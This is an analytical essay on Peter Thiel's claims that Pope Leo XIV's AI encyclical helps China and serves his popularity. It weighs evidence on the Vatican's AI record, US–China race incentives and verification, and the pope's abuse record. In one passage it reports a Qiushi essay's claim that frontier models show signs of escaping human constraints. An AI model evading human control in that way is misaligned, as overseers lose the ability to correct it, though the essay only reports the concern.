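Thiel told Robinson that countries should perhaps have trade treaties, provided that the negotiators don't believe in free trade and so hold out for good terms. He could set the same condition for an AI treaty. But his theory lacks a way to tell an acceptable agreement from a step towards tyranny, and he doesn't intend to supply one. Reason reports that he refused to give his San Francisco audience a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and told them to think for themselves.

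Reason's largely sympathetic account compares Thiel's warning with *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the historian Robert Higgs argued that governments gain powers in emergencies and keep some of them afterwards. This is the strongest part of Thiel's argument. He describes how the Patriot Act, tax treaties, sanctions and the centralised payment network SWIFT have made it "quite difficult to hide one's money". Some people won't regret that change, but those who want AI rules should take the general point seriously. It supports giving such rules expiry dates and court review, though it does not show that a government should make no rules.

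### What the theory implies about motives

This argument applies whatever a person's motive for warning about AI, so someone could accept all of it without knowing whether Leo or Obama means what he says. Lichtenberg describes the legionnaires as unwitting and "dangerously naive" people who help to build institutions that a tyrant will later use. A pope who sincerely worried about AI would serve that tyrant as well as one who raised the subject because it was popular, and perhaps better, since he would be less likely to drop it when it stopped being popular.

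The popularity charge also reverses the order of events. In the theory, the talk creates the fear. In Nashville, Thiel said that AI was already unpopular and that the two men wanted to take advantage of this. A politician can do both by using an existing fear and then adding to it. But to show that Obama or Leo did so, Thiel would need evidence about them in particular, which the theory cannot provide. He developed the theory before either man gave him a reason to accuse them. He was discussing Schmitt and the katechon on the podcast Conversations with Tyler in February 2024, more than a year before Leo became pope.

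His earlier complaint that Leo was helping China without meaning to is closer to the theory, because both concern unintended effects. A worry about papal power that he voiced in San Francisco is also closer. One form of the world state he fears is "caesaropapist", with a single authority ruling both church and state. According to Reason, Thiel said that Vance was "too close to the Pope" and that he hoped the two would have more conflicts. This worry gives Thiel a reason to resist any pope, even an honest one, who tries to influence legislation on any subject.

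### Objections and replies

In March 2026, Thiel lectured on the theory in Rome, to people who knew the theology. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) reports that Paolo Benanti, a priest who had advised Pope Francis on AI, compared Thiel's plan to a "theological regime change". Benanti also published an essay whose title asked whether Thiel should be burned at the stake. Thiel seems to be referring to him in the 2026 essay when he complains about a priest who raised that question without attending the talk. Thiel says the priest was accusing him only of heresy "against the liberal consensus".

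Avvenire objected that Thiel's Antichrist could be anyone who sets limits to progress. This fairly describes his San Francisco remarks, in which the category includes both a climate activist and a philosopher. Thiel often says he means only those who want a world government to impose the limits, but he also attacked Leo, whose appeal to companies to build ethical guardrails into their models involves no government.

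Massimo Faggioli, a Catholic theologian in Dublin, was more worried about the movement than about the doctrine. About a week after the second essay appeared, he warned Europe's elites of a "new theological wave" from America, in an article summarised by Kathpress' *USA-Experte warnt Europa vor neuer Technokraten-Theologie*. He thinks Europeans' old categories of religion and politics no longer explain what authoritarian technocrats who pose as theologians are doing. Protestants have also objected. In Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026), Leonardo De Chirico says Thiel aspires to lead a movement that combines ideas about the end times with support for rule by the rich. These criticisms of Thiel's aims do not refute his argument.

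Other critics attack the argument itself, starting with its use of the Bible. Michaelson points out that in Paul's letter, disaster surprises the complacent people who say "peace and safety", while the faithful expect it. Thiel nearly reverses this by treating the people who warn of disaster as the dangerous ones. He could reply that the Antichrist first frightens people and then lulls them into complacency before the end comes, but that sequence is his own addition, since the verse mentions neither a ruler nor a scare.

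In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Farrow (2026) rejects the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon. He argues that Paul or John could never have answered "neither", because the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and perishes in it. Thiel told Robinson something similar in 2024, saying that the Antichrist comes first, his world state fails, and Armageddon follows. But Thiel also said that asking "Antichrist or Armageddon" pushes people to look for a third way, and the essay a year later took that approach.

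Farrow agrees with them that fear of experiment is no solution. But he asks whose prudence should guide experiment, and doubts it should be that of technology investors, who don't trust one another's prudence. He also thinks the lust for power is what needs restraining, and that new inventions cannot restrain it.

Wolfgang Palaver, the Austrian theologian whose scholarship introduced Thiel to Schmitt, is Thiel's most awkward critic. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), Palaver traces the katechon to archaic religion and denies that it is a Christian idea. He adds that Girard saw great danger in a new union of church and state and thought that sincere Christian practice restrained evil well enough. Thiel's remarks about Vance show that he fears that union too, but he and Palaver differ over whether Christians need a powerful state to protect them in the meantime.

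Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost 25 years, offers a way around the biblical objections. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, he treats the Antichrist as a model for thinking about a world state of total "safety", useful to Jews and unbelievers as well as Christians. On this reading, it hardly matters whether Thiel interprets Paul correctly. But then the theory can't draw authority from Paul either, and it depends on its claims about regulation and world government, for which the evidence is thin. Lonsdale also stresses that the restrainer can become the thing it restrains, which he considers one of Thiel's deepest points.

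The most common objection is that the theory is too convenient. Lichtenberg writes that it describes "everyone who wants to regulate Peter Thiel", whose companies benefit from light regulation, and that it shuts down debate, since nobody can discuss a rule in good faith with an agent of the Antichrist. The complaint about debate seems to me the stronger one, although Thiel does tell audiences to argue and think for themselves. The charge of convenience is weaker than it appears, because Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel may be sincere and some of what Thiel says is inconvenient for him. For example, Thiel admitted in San Francisco that PayPal and Palantir had been "partially co-opted" by the system he fears.

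A belief can serve a person's interests and still be both honest and true. If Thiel can use that defence, so can Obama and the pope.

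## Thiel's public claim that the pope's position helps China

Thiel made the China charge publicly, so knowing what he said does not require a leaked recording. It is also a better argument than the popularity charge, because he explains how the harm would come about.

### Aspen and Berlin

On 30 June, Thiel shared a panel at the Aspen Ideas Festival with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The panel was not recorded, but reporters could take notes, according to the CNN report quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *JD Vance's puppet master having a very normal one* (2026). According to the headline of Walters's report for CNN, Thiel said that the pope is "working for the Chinese Communists". He meant that Leo was doing so inadvertently. In National Catholic Reporter's summary, Thiel argued that *Magnifica Humanitas* might influence American policymakers but that Chinese leaders were unlikely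 to heed it, so it could slow only the American side of the "race between the U.S. and China".

The audience laughed. CNN Chile's *Peter Thiel acusa al Papa León XIV* (2026) lists other provocative remarks Thiel made that day. He likened the European Union to a bad AI that turns its citizens into background characters in a video game, and he accused Anthropic, without evidence, of planning to rig the 2028 election for the Democrats. Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, told National Catholic Reporter that the remarks about Leo "seemed designed more to provoke than engage".

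But Thiel repeated the argument three months later, at greater length and more carefully. On 24 September he was in Berlin to receive the Axel Springer Award, which the German publisher of that name had previously given to Sam Altman and Elon Musk, among others, according to Leipziger Zeitung's *And the 2026 Axel Springer Award goes to Peter Thiel* (2026). He made his remarks about the pope in a podcast interview with the company's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, released the same day, rather than at the ceremony.

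Constantin (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China*, reports Thiel's argument that the Chinese Communist Party "is not going to listen to the pope", whereas "there's a chance people in the U.S. will", so the encyclical was in effect working for the party. Thiel added, "I'm not saying he was an agent of the communists," but called Leo "a useful idiot for the CCP", a Cold War insult for someone who serves a cause without understanding it. Hale notes that Thiel conceded in the same interview that "maybe it was too harsh". Thiel blamed American hostility to AI on Americans and did not suggest that Beijing was behind it.

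The Vatican did not respond to requests for comment after either occasion. Politico first reported the podcast remarks and published the Nashville recordings two weeks later. Its owner, Axel Springer, had just given Thiel a prize when the recordings were published, which makes it harder to dismiss the report on them as the work of a hostile company.

### A two-country example

Martina Bär, a theologian at the University of Graz, summarizes Thiel's worry in general terms as authoritarian states developing AI without restraint while democracies hold themselves back, partly under the influence of moral authorities such as the Vatican (Bär, in *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity*). This worry could apply even if the pope is right about the dangers, because a wise appeal can still do harm if only one of two rivals acts on it.

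In a simple example with invented numbers, the United States and China can each either race ahead with AI or restrain themselves. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth 4 points and the other loses 4. Racing is also dangerous, and an accident would hurt everyone, so each country that races lowers both countries' scores by 3 points.

| | China races | China restrains itself |
|---|---|---|
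| **US races** | US −6, China −6 | US +1, China −7 |
| **US restrains itself** | US −7, China +1 | US 0, China 0 |

When both countries race, each scores −6. If an appeal persuades only the United States to stop, the American score falls to −7 and the Chinese score rises to +1. The world is safer because only one country is racing, but China gets all of the benefit. This is Thiel's argument, and it is correct given these numbers.

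The result depends on the advantage being worth more than the danger. If each racing country lowers both countries' scores by 5 points instead of 3, then both get −10 when both race, and the United States gets −9 by stopping alone. Stopping now benefits the United States too, though China still gains far more. Thiel's phrase "working for" China leaves out the possibility that a policy can help a rival and still be worth adopting.

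Assuming that AI will be extremely powerful doesn't help much either, because greater power would increase the advantage of being ahead but probably also make an accident worse.

Both countries do much better if both hold back (0 each) than if both race (−6 each). But with the numbers in the table, each country does better by cheating. If China keeps its promise, the United States gets +1 by secretly racing and 0 by keeping its own promise. China has the same incentive, so a promise that nobody can check gives little assurance.

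Inspections change this. Suppose that when inspectors catch a country cheating, the other country starts racing again at once, and both end up back at −6. A country that cheats then gets +1 if it isn't caught and −6 if it is. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection is above one in seven, so the inspectors can be far from perfect. They need to be better when the prize is larger. If the advantage is worth 12 points instead of 4, the chance of detection has to be above 60%. They also have to be quick, because a country that cheats for a year before anyone notices may keep its lead.

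### What the pope asked for, and who was listening

According to Hale's summary, *Magnifica Humanitas* asks governments in general, not just the United States, for binding limits on AI, above all on the battlefield. CNN described the pope as pushing for stronger international oversight. Thiel was objecting to the bottom left-hand corner of the example's table, but Leo was asking for the bottom right.

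Thiel could fairly reply that an appeal addressed to everyone affects only those who listen. American voters can press their government to follow the pope's advice much more easily than Chinese citizens can. It would be unreasonable to judge the encyclical only by what Leo hoped it would do.

But by the same standard, Thiel needs evidence that Americans were acting on the pope's position, and there was little in 2026. Congress had still not required safety tests of new models. Vice President Vance, the most prominent Catholic in the government, had told an international summit in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation was the danger. Hale, a critic of Vance, presents this as Thiel's argument. Congress may still pass strict rules, especially now that Democrats have won both chambers, but its members have many reasons to do so besides a papal letter.

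Thiel's reasoning would also count against almost any moral appeal that free countries are more likely to heed than dictatorships, including papal appeals for nuclear disarmament during the Cold War. In *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, Faggioli (2026) recalls that John XXIII's encyclical *Pacem in Terris*, published after the Cuban Missile Crisis, dismayed Western political and diplomatic elites because it moved the Vatican away from its supposed role as the West's chaplain. Four months after it appeared, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

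The encyclical probably had little to do with the treaty, but the treaty shows what verification can do. Each side could detect the other's above-ground explosions from a distance. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections, so they left those tests out.

Limits on AI can also be hard to verify. Inspectors could watch the data centres where companies train frontier models, but they would struggle to find a finished model, which fits on ordinary storage devices, or to tell whether a drone's software lets it choose its own targets. Thiel's argument is therefore strongest on military AI, where Leo most wants limits, because an unrestrained rival is most dangerous there and cheating is easiest to hide.

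### Whether China ignores the risks

In Berlin, Thiel said that the Chinese Communist Party would not listen to the pope. That is very likely true, since the party is officially atheist and has spent decades trying to control the Catholic Church in China. But his argument depends on the broader premise that China will not restrain its AI companies for any reason, and a government that ignores the pope may still fear AI enough to restrain them.

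Signs of such fear appeared before Thiel spoke in Berlin. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai with a speech in favour of global governance of the technology. Faggioli reports that influential Catholic observers disagreed about whether China was sincere.

The signs were clearer in November. On the 3rd, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng (November 2026) reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies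 Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

None of this proves that China will hold back. A country that is behind has an interest in talking about global limits, because limits would slow the leader most, and plans for legislation restrict nobody until they are enforced. The Qiushi essay is somewhat better evidence than a speech to foreign guests, since the journal's main readers are party officials. Beijing ordering a company to withhold a powerful model, or letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, would be much stronger evidence.

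China already regulates AI, though. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Much of this regulation is censorship, and it may do little about the risks that worry Leo. But it shows that the Chinese government is willing to burden its own AI companies when it sees a threat to its control, and an AI that escaped human control would be such a threat.

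Thiel's premise was overstated in June and looked weaker by the end of the year. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that U.S. officials cannot yet rely on Chinese restraint. That is a good reason to insist on verification, which is compatible with the pope's request for international rules.

### How much of a lead the United States could lose

A country loses more by restraining itself unilaterally when a rival is close behind. In late 2026 the strongest public models were American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. The gap is hard to state more precisely because it varies with the task and the leading American companies had stronger models they had not released. In his reply to Thiel in National Catholic Reporter, David Gibson of Fordham University said that the Chinese were "actually running ahead" in the race to "anything-goes-AI", which was wrong if he meant that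 their models were better.

A lead of some months is small enough to make Thiel's worry reasonable, but how much a rule would shrink that lead depends on the rule. If every new American model had to wait 30 days for safety tests, the public would get each one a month later, but the delays would not add up, because companies could keep developing the next model during the wait. A year-long American ban on training frontier models, however, might well give China the lead.

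The race is also less simple than the example suggests because Chinese companies have learned partly from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, slower progress in American models would slow China as well.

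Second, the United States can hold China back without its consent by restricting its access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had got round earlier restrictions by using chips in data centres abroad, but an American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for many of these arrangements. The Business Times (November 2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to chips abroad. The article's sources were unnamed, and Chinese companies may find other ways to get chips. Still, a government worried about losing its lead could combine safety rules at home with tighter chip controls, an option Thiel's argument leaves out.

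### Why this is not evidence about the pope's motives

Thiel's claim that the pope's position helps China would fail if China signed a strict AI treaty, but his claim that Leo is seeking popularity would not be affected, because it concerns Leo's reasons for writing. Both claims assume that Americans are receptive to criticism of AI. If they are, both become somewhat more plausible, partly because a popular message is more likely to change policy, but public opinion does not show what Leo was thinking.

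The popularity charge is hard to reconcile with Thiel's description of Leo as a useful idiot, a term that normally implies sincerity. He was still using the term in the podcast released on 24 September, but by 5 October at the latest he was accusing the pope of cynicism in Nashville. He is not known to have said what he learned about the pope's motives in between.

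## The pope's record on AI, and the claim that it distracts from the abuse scandals

Thiel said in Nashville that Leo had needed a popular subject and "found it in AI". But the Vatican began working on AI before most people had used a chatbot, and Leo took over that work when he became pope.

### The Vatican and AI before Leo

In February 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Pontifical Academy for Life presented the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The academy is a Vatican body concerned mainly with medical ethics. Microsoft and IBM signed the call, along with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister. The document sets out six principles for AI: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Signing was voluntary, and there were no inspectors or penalties.

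In June 2024, five months after his appeal for a binding treaty, Pope Francis became the first pope to take part in a G7 summit, where he called AI an "exciting and fearsome" tool. He asked the leaders to work towards banning lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being.

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence that Francis had approved. They hoped AI would improve farming and education and help doctors diagnose illness, but they worried about the power of the few companies that control it. When discussing weapons, they cited researchers who fear AI could threaten humanity's survival, and said this danger deserved serious attention. The Vatican had therefore addressed even the most extreme fear about AI before Leo became pope.

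Francis was under heavy pressure over abuse when the Vatican took up AI. A year before the Rome Call, he had summoned bishops from around the world to a summit on the scandals. A defender of Thiel could therefore apply the accusation to Francis. But Thiel's explanation depends on AI being unpopular, and in early 2020 most people had given it little thought, so a list of principles signed by Microsoft would have been a poor way to distract from the scandals.

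### Leo's first year

On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, Leo told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers' rights during the industrial revolution, including the right to form associations. Leo said that the Church now faced another industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that he named AI as one of humanity's biggest challenges within days of his election.

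This is good evidence against sudden opportunism. A new pope announces his name almost immediately after accepting the office, so Leo probably had his reasons before he had a worldwide public to please, though he could have tidied up his explanation over the next two days. By May 2025, many Americans were also already more worried than hopeful about AI. The Vatican was interested in AI before that worry arose, but most of Leo's own public record on the subject dates from after his election.

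Leo spoke about AI repeatedly, usually to audiences with some connection to the technology. In June 2025 he wrote to a conference on AI in Rome that people had sometimes used it nobly, to promote greater equality, but could also misuse it for selfish gain or to stir up conflict. In October he told news agencies that the algorithms governing information must not be "in the hands of a few", according to The Star's *Pope hails role of news agencies in 'post-truth', AI world* (2025). He had a personal reason for concern, because people had used AI to make fake videos of him giving speeches. In November, speaking by video link, he told American Catholic teenagers not to let AI do their homework. In his annual message on the media, in January 2026, he warned about chatbots that imitate affection.

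Leo's first major document, *Dilexi te*, was not about AI either. It is an exhortation on love for the poor that Francis began and Leo completed and published in October 2025.

### What "disarming" AI means

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and released it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date fits the reason he had given for his name a year earlier, but it doesn't prove much, since 135 is not a very round number and he could have waited. The letter's length is better evidence of early planning. Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026) gives it as 42,000 words in five chapters, which would normally take months to prepare. Leo had probably chosen the subject well before AI became an issue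 in the 2026 American elections.

The best-known phrase in the encyclical is that AI "needs to be disarmed". Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* (2026) reports that Leo explained the phrase in his speech at the launch. He recalled the Church's long support for nuclear disarmament and said that any great technological power needs moral discernment and public accountability. Developments Today's *A major moral intervention in the AI debate* summarizes his aim as freeing AI from systems that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death, and making it serve the common good.

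Disarming AI in this sense means changing what people use it for and who controls it. Leo asks that AI serve the common good, so he must believe it can do some good. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore a little misleading, because the Church wants governments to get rid of those altogether, and someone who read only the headlines could easily think Leo wanted the same for AI.

His warnings were also conditional. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports his warning that AI risks deepening inequality, weakening human relationships and concentrating power unless ethical oversight guides it. In August he warned that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*. Thiel also fears that technology will give someone too much power, but he is thinking of a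 world government, while Leo is worried about a few companies as well. Each has reason to be uneasy about the other's remedy, because regulators strong enough to control the largest AI companies would be powerful too, and without such regulators the companies would answer mainly to their owners.

Leo's requests vary in how much they would restrict AI:

- **Companies** should build strong ethical guardrails into their models, which the leading ones say they already do.
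- **Governments** should regulate AI robustly and slow its development. They should also accept binding limits, especially on its use in war.
- **International bodies** should have a stronger role in overseeing the technology.

Leo opposes some uses of AI, most firmly in weapons, and wants the rest to develop more slowly and under rules, so it is unfair to say that he "opposes AI." His request for a slowdown comes closest to opposition, since a long enough delay can amount to a ban. But Dario Amodei also asked for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was building some of the most capable models in the world. Thiel could accurately have said that the pope wants governments to restrain AI, and still made the same accusation about motive.

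There is some evidence that Leo wanted publicity. At the launch, he admitted that "disarmed" was a forceful word and said the moment called for language capable of "awakening consciences". He also presented the encyclical in person, which popes do not usually do, and shared the event with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. But anyone who wants to change minds needs attention, whether or not they care about being liked. And if Leo had mainly wanted to benefit from hostility to AI companies, inviting one of their founders would have been a strange choice. ABC News describes the event as part of a Vatican effort to engage Silicon Valley on the human costs of AI.

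### The disagreement with Trump

On 28 September 2026, a few hours before Thiel's first Nashville lecture, Leo was flying home from a four-day visit to France. A reporter asked him what countries, especially the United States and China, should do to keep AI from posing catastrophic risks. President Trump had called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax". Leo said he did not think the concerns were "fake news", and that political leaders, AI companies and others should meet to discuss what was already happening and what might come. He added, "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen."

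His answer bears on Thiel's popularity charge, though he gave it before Thiel's lecture. He rejected the idea that people had made up the danger for financial or other gain. Trump had made a similar charge when he called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" by his political opponents. Trump and Thiel both explain warnings about AI by what the people giving them stand to gain. But Thiel's claim is easier to defend, because he accepts that technology could destroy humanity and still suspects the motives of people who talk about it.

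Leo sounded calm, saying that he was not "in panic mode" and slept at night. He attributed the concerns to AI experts. Someone trying to exploit public fear would have reason to sound more alarmed, although a calm manner can also win people over. Leo had evidently been following the subject, since he mentioned a report from that afternoon about the chip company Nvidia adding guardrails to AI. The midterm elections were five weeks away and AI was an issue in them, but a reporter, not Leo, had raised the subject.

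Trump and Leo were closer in practice than their language suggests. Trump had signed the order on voluntary testing in June. When Xi Jinping visited Washington the week before Leo's flight, he and Trump agreed to explore a way of notifying each other about AI incidents that affect national security. Trump still dismissed calls for regulation, whereas Leo wanted binding rules.

Leo and Trump had already quarrelled over other things. In April, after Leo had opposed the war in Iran, Trump posted, "If I wasn't in the White House, Leo wouldn't be in the Vatican." Leo told reporters that he was not a politician and did not want a debate with the president, according to the American bishops' conference article *Following Trump's critical post, Pope Leo continues his plea for peace*. He has also criticised Trump's treatment of migrants. Leo's positions on the war, migrants and AI are all close to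 what Francis taught. That makes it less likely that he picked AI as a convenient quarrel, although contradicting Trump presumably pleases some people as much as it annoys others. It hurts his standing among American Catholics, because most of those who voted in 2024 voted for Trump.

### Leo's record on abuse

Leo was already under pressure over the abuse scandals when he took up AI, partly over his own conduct. In March 2025, about six weeks before his election, the Survivors Network of those Abused by Priests (SNAP) filed a complaint against him. *What Has Pope Leo Done to Tackle Abuse in the Catholic Church?* (Stanton, 2026) describes its two main allegations.

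The first dates from 2000, when Leo, then Robert Prevost, led the Augustinian order's Chicago province. SNAP says he approved an arrangement that let James Ray, a priest accused of sexually abusing 13 minors, live in a friary near an elementary school. Ray stayed until 2002. The Church had restricted his ministry, and the head of the friary had agreed to monitor him, but SNAP says Prevost knew Ray was dangerous.

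The second concerns Chiclayo in Peru, where Prevost was bishop. In 2022 three women told him that two priests had abused them as children. They say he failed to open a preliminary investigation, inform the civil authorities or adequately restrict the priests. The diocese said that it had suspended one priest and that the other was no longer active because of his age and health.

His defenders cite another case in Peru. Daniel Rober, the Catholic studies professor who criticised Thiel's Aspen remarks, told Newsweek that Prevost took "forthright action" over the Sodalitium Christianae Vitae, a conservative Catholic organisation facing accusations of sexual and spiritual abuse. The Vatican dissolved it shortly before Prevost was elected pope. Rober thinks Leo's overall record shows a "learning curve" and that some of the decisions people now criticise "hold up relatively well for the period".

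As pope, Leo has often spoken about abuse. In his first long interview, published in September 2025, he called it a real crisis that the Church had not resolved, and said the great majority of people who make accusations are telling the truth. He also said some priests had faced false accusations, and that the Church could not focus only on abuse. The next month he met members of Ending Clergy Abuse, an international coalition of survivors and activists.

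Leo continued to speak publicly about abuse after the encyclical. In Spain on 8 June 2026, two weeks after its release, he denounced the "scourge" of abuse by clergy (CBS News, *Pope Leo denounces what he calls "scourge" of sexual abuse*, 2026). He spent nearly an hour in Madrid with six survivors, who suggested ways to make the Church's response more effective (O'Connell, *Pope Leo meets with 6 clergy abuse survivors in Spain*, 2026). In Lourdes on 27 September, he urged the Church to admit its failings and heal its "deep wounds", and a few hours later he met French survivors for two hours (The Straits Times, *Pope Leo pledges action on clergy abuse after meeting French survivors*, 2026). The survivors described the meeting as emotional (Dulle, *Pope Leo meets with survivors of abuse in Lourdes*, 2026). Thiel gave his first Nashville lecture the next evening, 28 September.

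Leo has changed less in the Church's rules. In June 2026, the Vatican's child-protection commission announced that he had approved new statutes for it. They are meant to strengthen its work helping local churches set up ways to report abuse and centres where victims can be heard. But the commission is mainly advisory and cannot discipline a bishop.

Critics therefore complain mostly about a lack of action. Ending Clergy Abuse wants a law for the whole Church that would permanently remove from ministry any priest found to have abused a child. The American bishops adopted such a rule for the United States in 2002, but many countries have nothing as strict. The French survivors praised Leo's empathy and frankness but pressed him to address "systemic" failures, according to The Catholic Register's *Moved by Pope Leo's empathy, French abuse survivors urged action*. Before the meeting, they had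 said that taking part did not mean dropping their demands. Some survivors' groups objected to the meeting because it involved seven individuals and left out representatives of established organisations, Corbet (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV will meet with the French abuse survivors*.

Corbet also cites a 2021 report estimating that priests, other clergy, church workers and volunteers had sexually abused 330,000 children in France over seven decades. The French Church has since set up an independent compensation system.

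Robert Orsi, a historian at Northwestern University, told Newsweek that Leo's frankness was "a welcome and courageous change". But he added that Leo is responsible for an institution with property and prestige to protect, and that this has long limited how the Church responds to victims. Orsi's criticism is more serious than Thiel's because it could apply even to a pope who talks about abuse regularly.

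### Whether AI displaced the subject

The scandals remained in the news while Leo was presumably preparing the encyclical. In France, people were still coming forward with allegations about the Catholic school Notre-Dame de Bétharram, and in the United States the Archdiocese of New Orleans agreed to pay survivors about $230 million. Leo seems to have faced steady pressure rather than a new crisis, though nobody appears to have measured whether coverage of abuse was rising in those months. The story had been bigger in 2002, after the Boston Globe's investigation, and again in 2018, when a Pennsylvania grand jury reported on more than 300 priests.

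The dates do not show him dropping the subject of abuse as he took up AI:

| Period | On AI | On abuse |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Message to a conference in Rome | Message for a play in Lima about a journalist who investigated the Sodalitium; new president for the child-protection commission |
| October 2025 | Speech to news agencies | Meeting with Ending Clergy Abuse |
| January–March 2026 | Annual message on the media | Remarks to a meeting of cardinals on listening to victims; address to the child-protection commission |
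| May–June 2026 | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Speech and meeting with survivors in Spain; new statutes for the commission |
| August–September 2026 | Warning about "economic colonialism"; reply to "fake news" | Meeting with survivors in Lourdes |

The table rules out the simplest version of Thiel's claim, that Leo stopped talking about abuse once he took up AI. It cannot show how much weight he gave each subject. A pope speaks in public several times a week, so it would be easy to assemble a similar table for almost any two topics. A 42,000-word encyclical is also a far bigger commitment than a meeting of an hour or two, and Leo has not written one about abuse.

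Even if Leo keeps talking about abuse, what he says about AI could distract from it if journalists write about AI instead. No one seems to have measured that either. A researcher could count the news stories about Leo that mention abuse and those that mention AI, before and after May 2026, and do the same with his speeches. They would need to compare the results with a similar period, such as Francis's second year, because interest in a new pope's past tends to fade anyway. A sharp fall in stories about abuse would show that the encyclical had drawn attention away from it, but not that Leo intended this.

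His travels are some evidence that he did not intend to distract from the scandals. Large groups of reporters follow a pope abroad, and on both trips Leo spoke publicly about abuse and met survivors with the press there. Such meetings could be good publicity that is easier than reform, as some survivors fear, but they would only make Leo look good on abuse if people were paying attention to it. In November, after Thiel's remarks had become public, Leo met more survivors in Peru and said that the Church needed to deal with "spiritual abuse", the misuse of religious authority to control people. That is weak evidence of his reasons for writing the encyclical, since by then he may have wanted to prove Thiel wrong.

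The early dates do not explain why AI got a whole encyclical in 2026. Francis had treated it as important without giving it one. The technology had become much more powerful since then, and Leo had committed himself to the subject by his choice of name. He may also have hoped that the Church, which many people know mainly for its scandals, would be heard on something else. His remark in the 2025 interview that the Church could not focus exclusively on abuse is consistent with that. This is the most plausible remaining version of Thiel's accusation, but it is much milder than the original, because Leo could want the Church to be heard on AI without wanting anyone to forget the victims. To show that Leo wanted people to forget them, Thiel would need evidence from inside the Vatican, such as a memo or an adviser's account of why Leo chose the subject, and he is not known to have offered any.

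## Obama's record on AI, and the claim that Democrats have no other ideas

Thiel's suspicion of Obama is more plausible than his suspicion of the pope. Obama is a politician, and he made his best-known remarks on AI to Democratic donors less than two months before an election. But he had been talking about AI for ten years by then, and his party had several bills on AI and a platform on other subjects.

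### The fundraiser in Manhattan

On 10 September 2026, Obama spoke at a private fundraiser in Manhattan with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. The New York Times reported his remarks three days later, using a partial transcript from Obama's office. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) quotes his main warning, that AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it".

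Most of the published remarks are political advice. Obama urged Jeffries, who expected to become speaker if the Democrats won the House, to prepare "a framework for a very public conversation" about AI. He also wanted the party's 2028 presidential candidates to make AI a central issue and to have "a very clear plan" for its safety and economic effects, according to Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026). He suggested some wording: "Here's our plan for making sure our kids are not corrupted by this." On jobs, he asked where the losses would fall and what the country would do if many more people could not find full-time work, but he did not offer a policy.

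Obama said he was not a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. He thought AI could do a lot of good if people got it under control, for example by speeding up medical research and helping to cure diseases (Elmelund, 2026, *Obama slår alarm*, in the Danish newspaper B.T.). This is hard to reconcile with Thiel's suggestion that Obama simply wants Democrats to "oppose AI".

AI was already in the news that week because a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. But Obama spoke two days before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, so he was not just repeating what the heads of the companies had said.

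### Trump and the "negative forces"

President Trump gave a very different view on the day the Times published its report. At the Irish Open, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) quotes him as answering that "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces", which he did not identify, were "bringing up things that won't happen". He added that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins".

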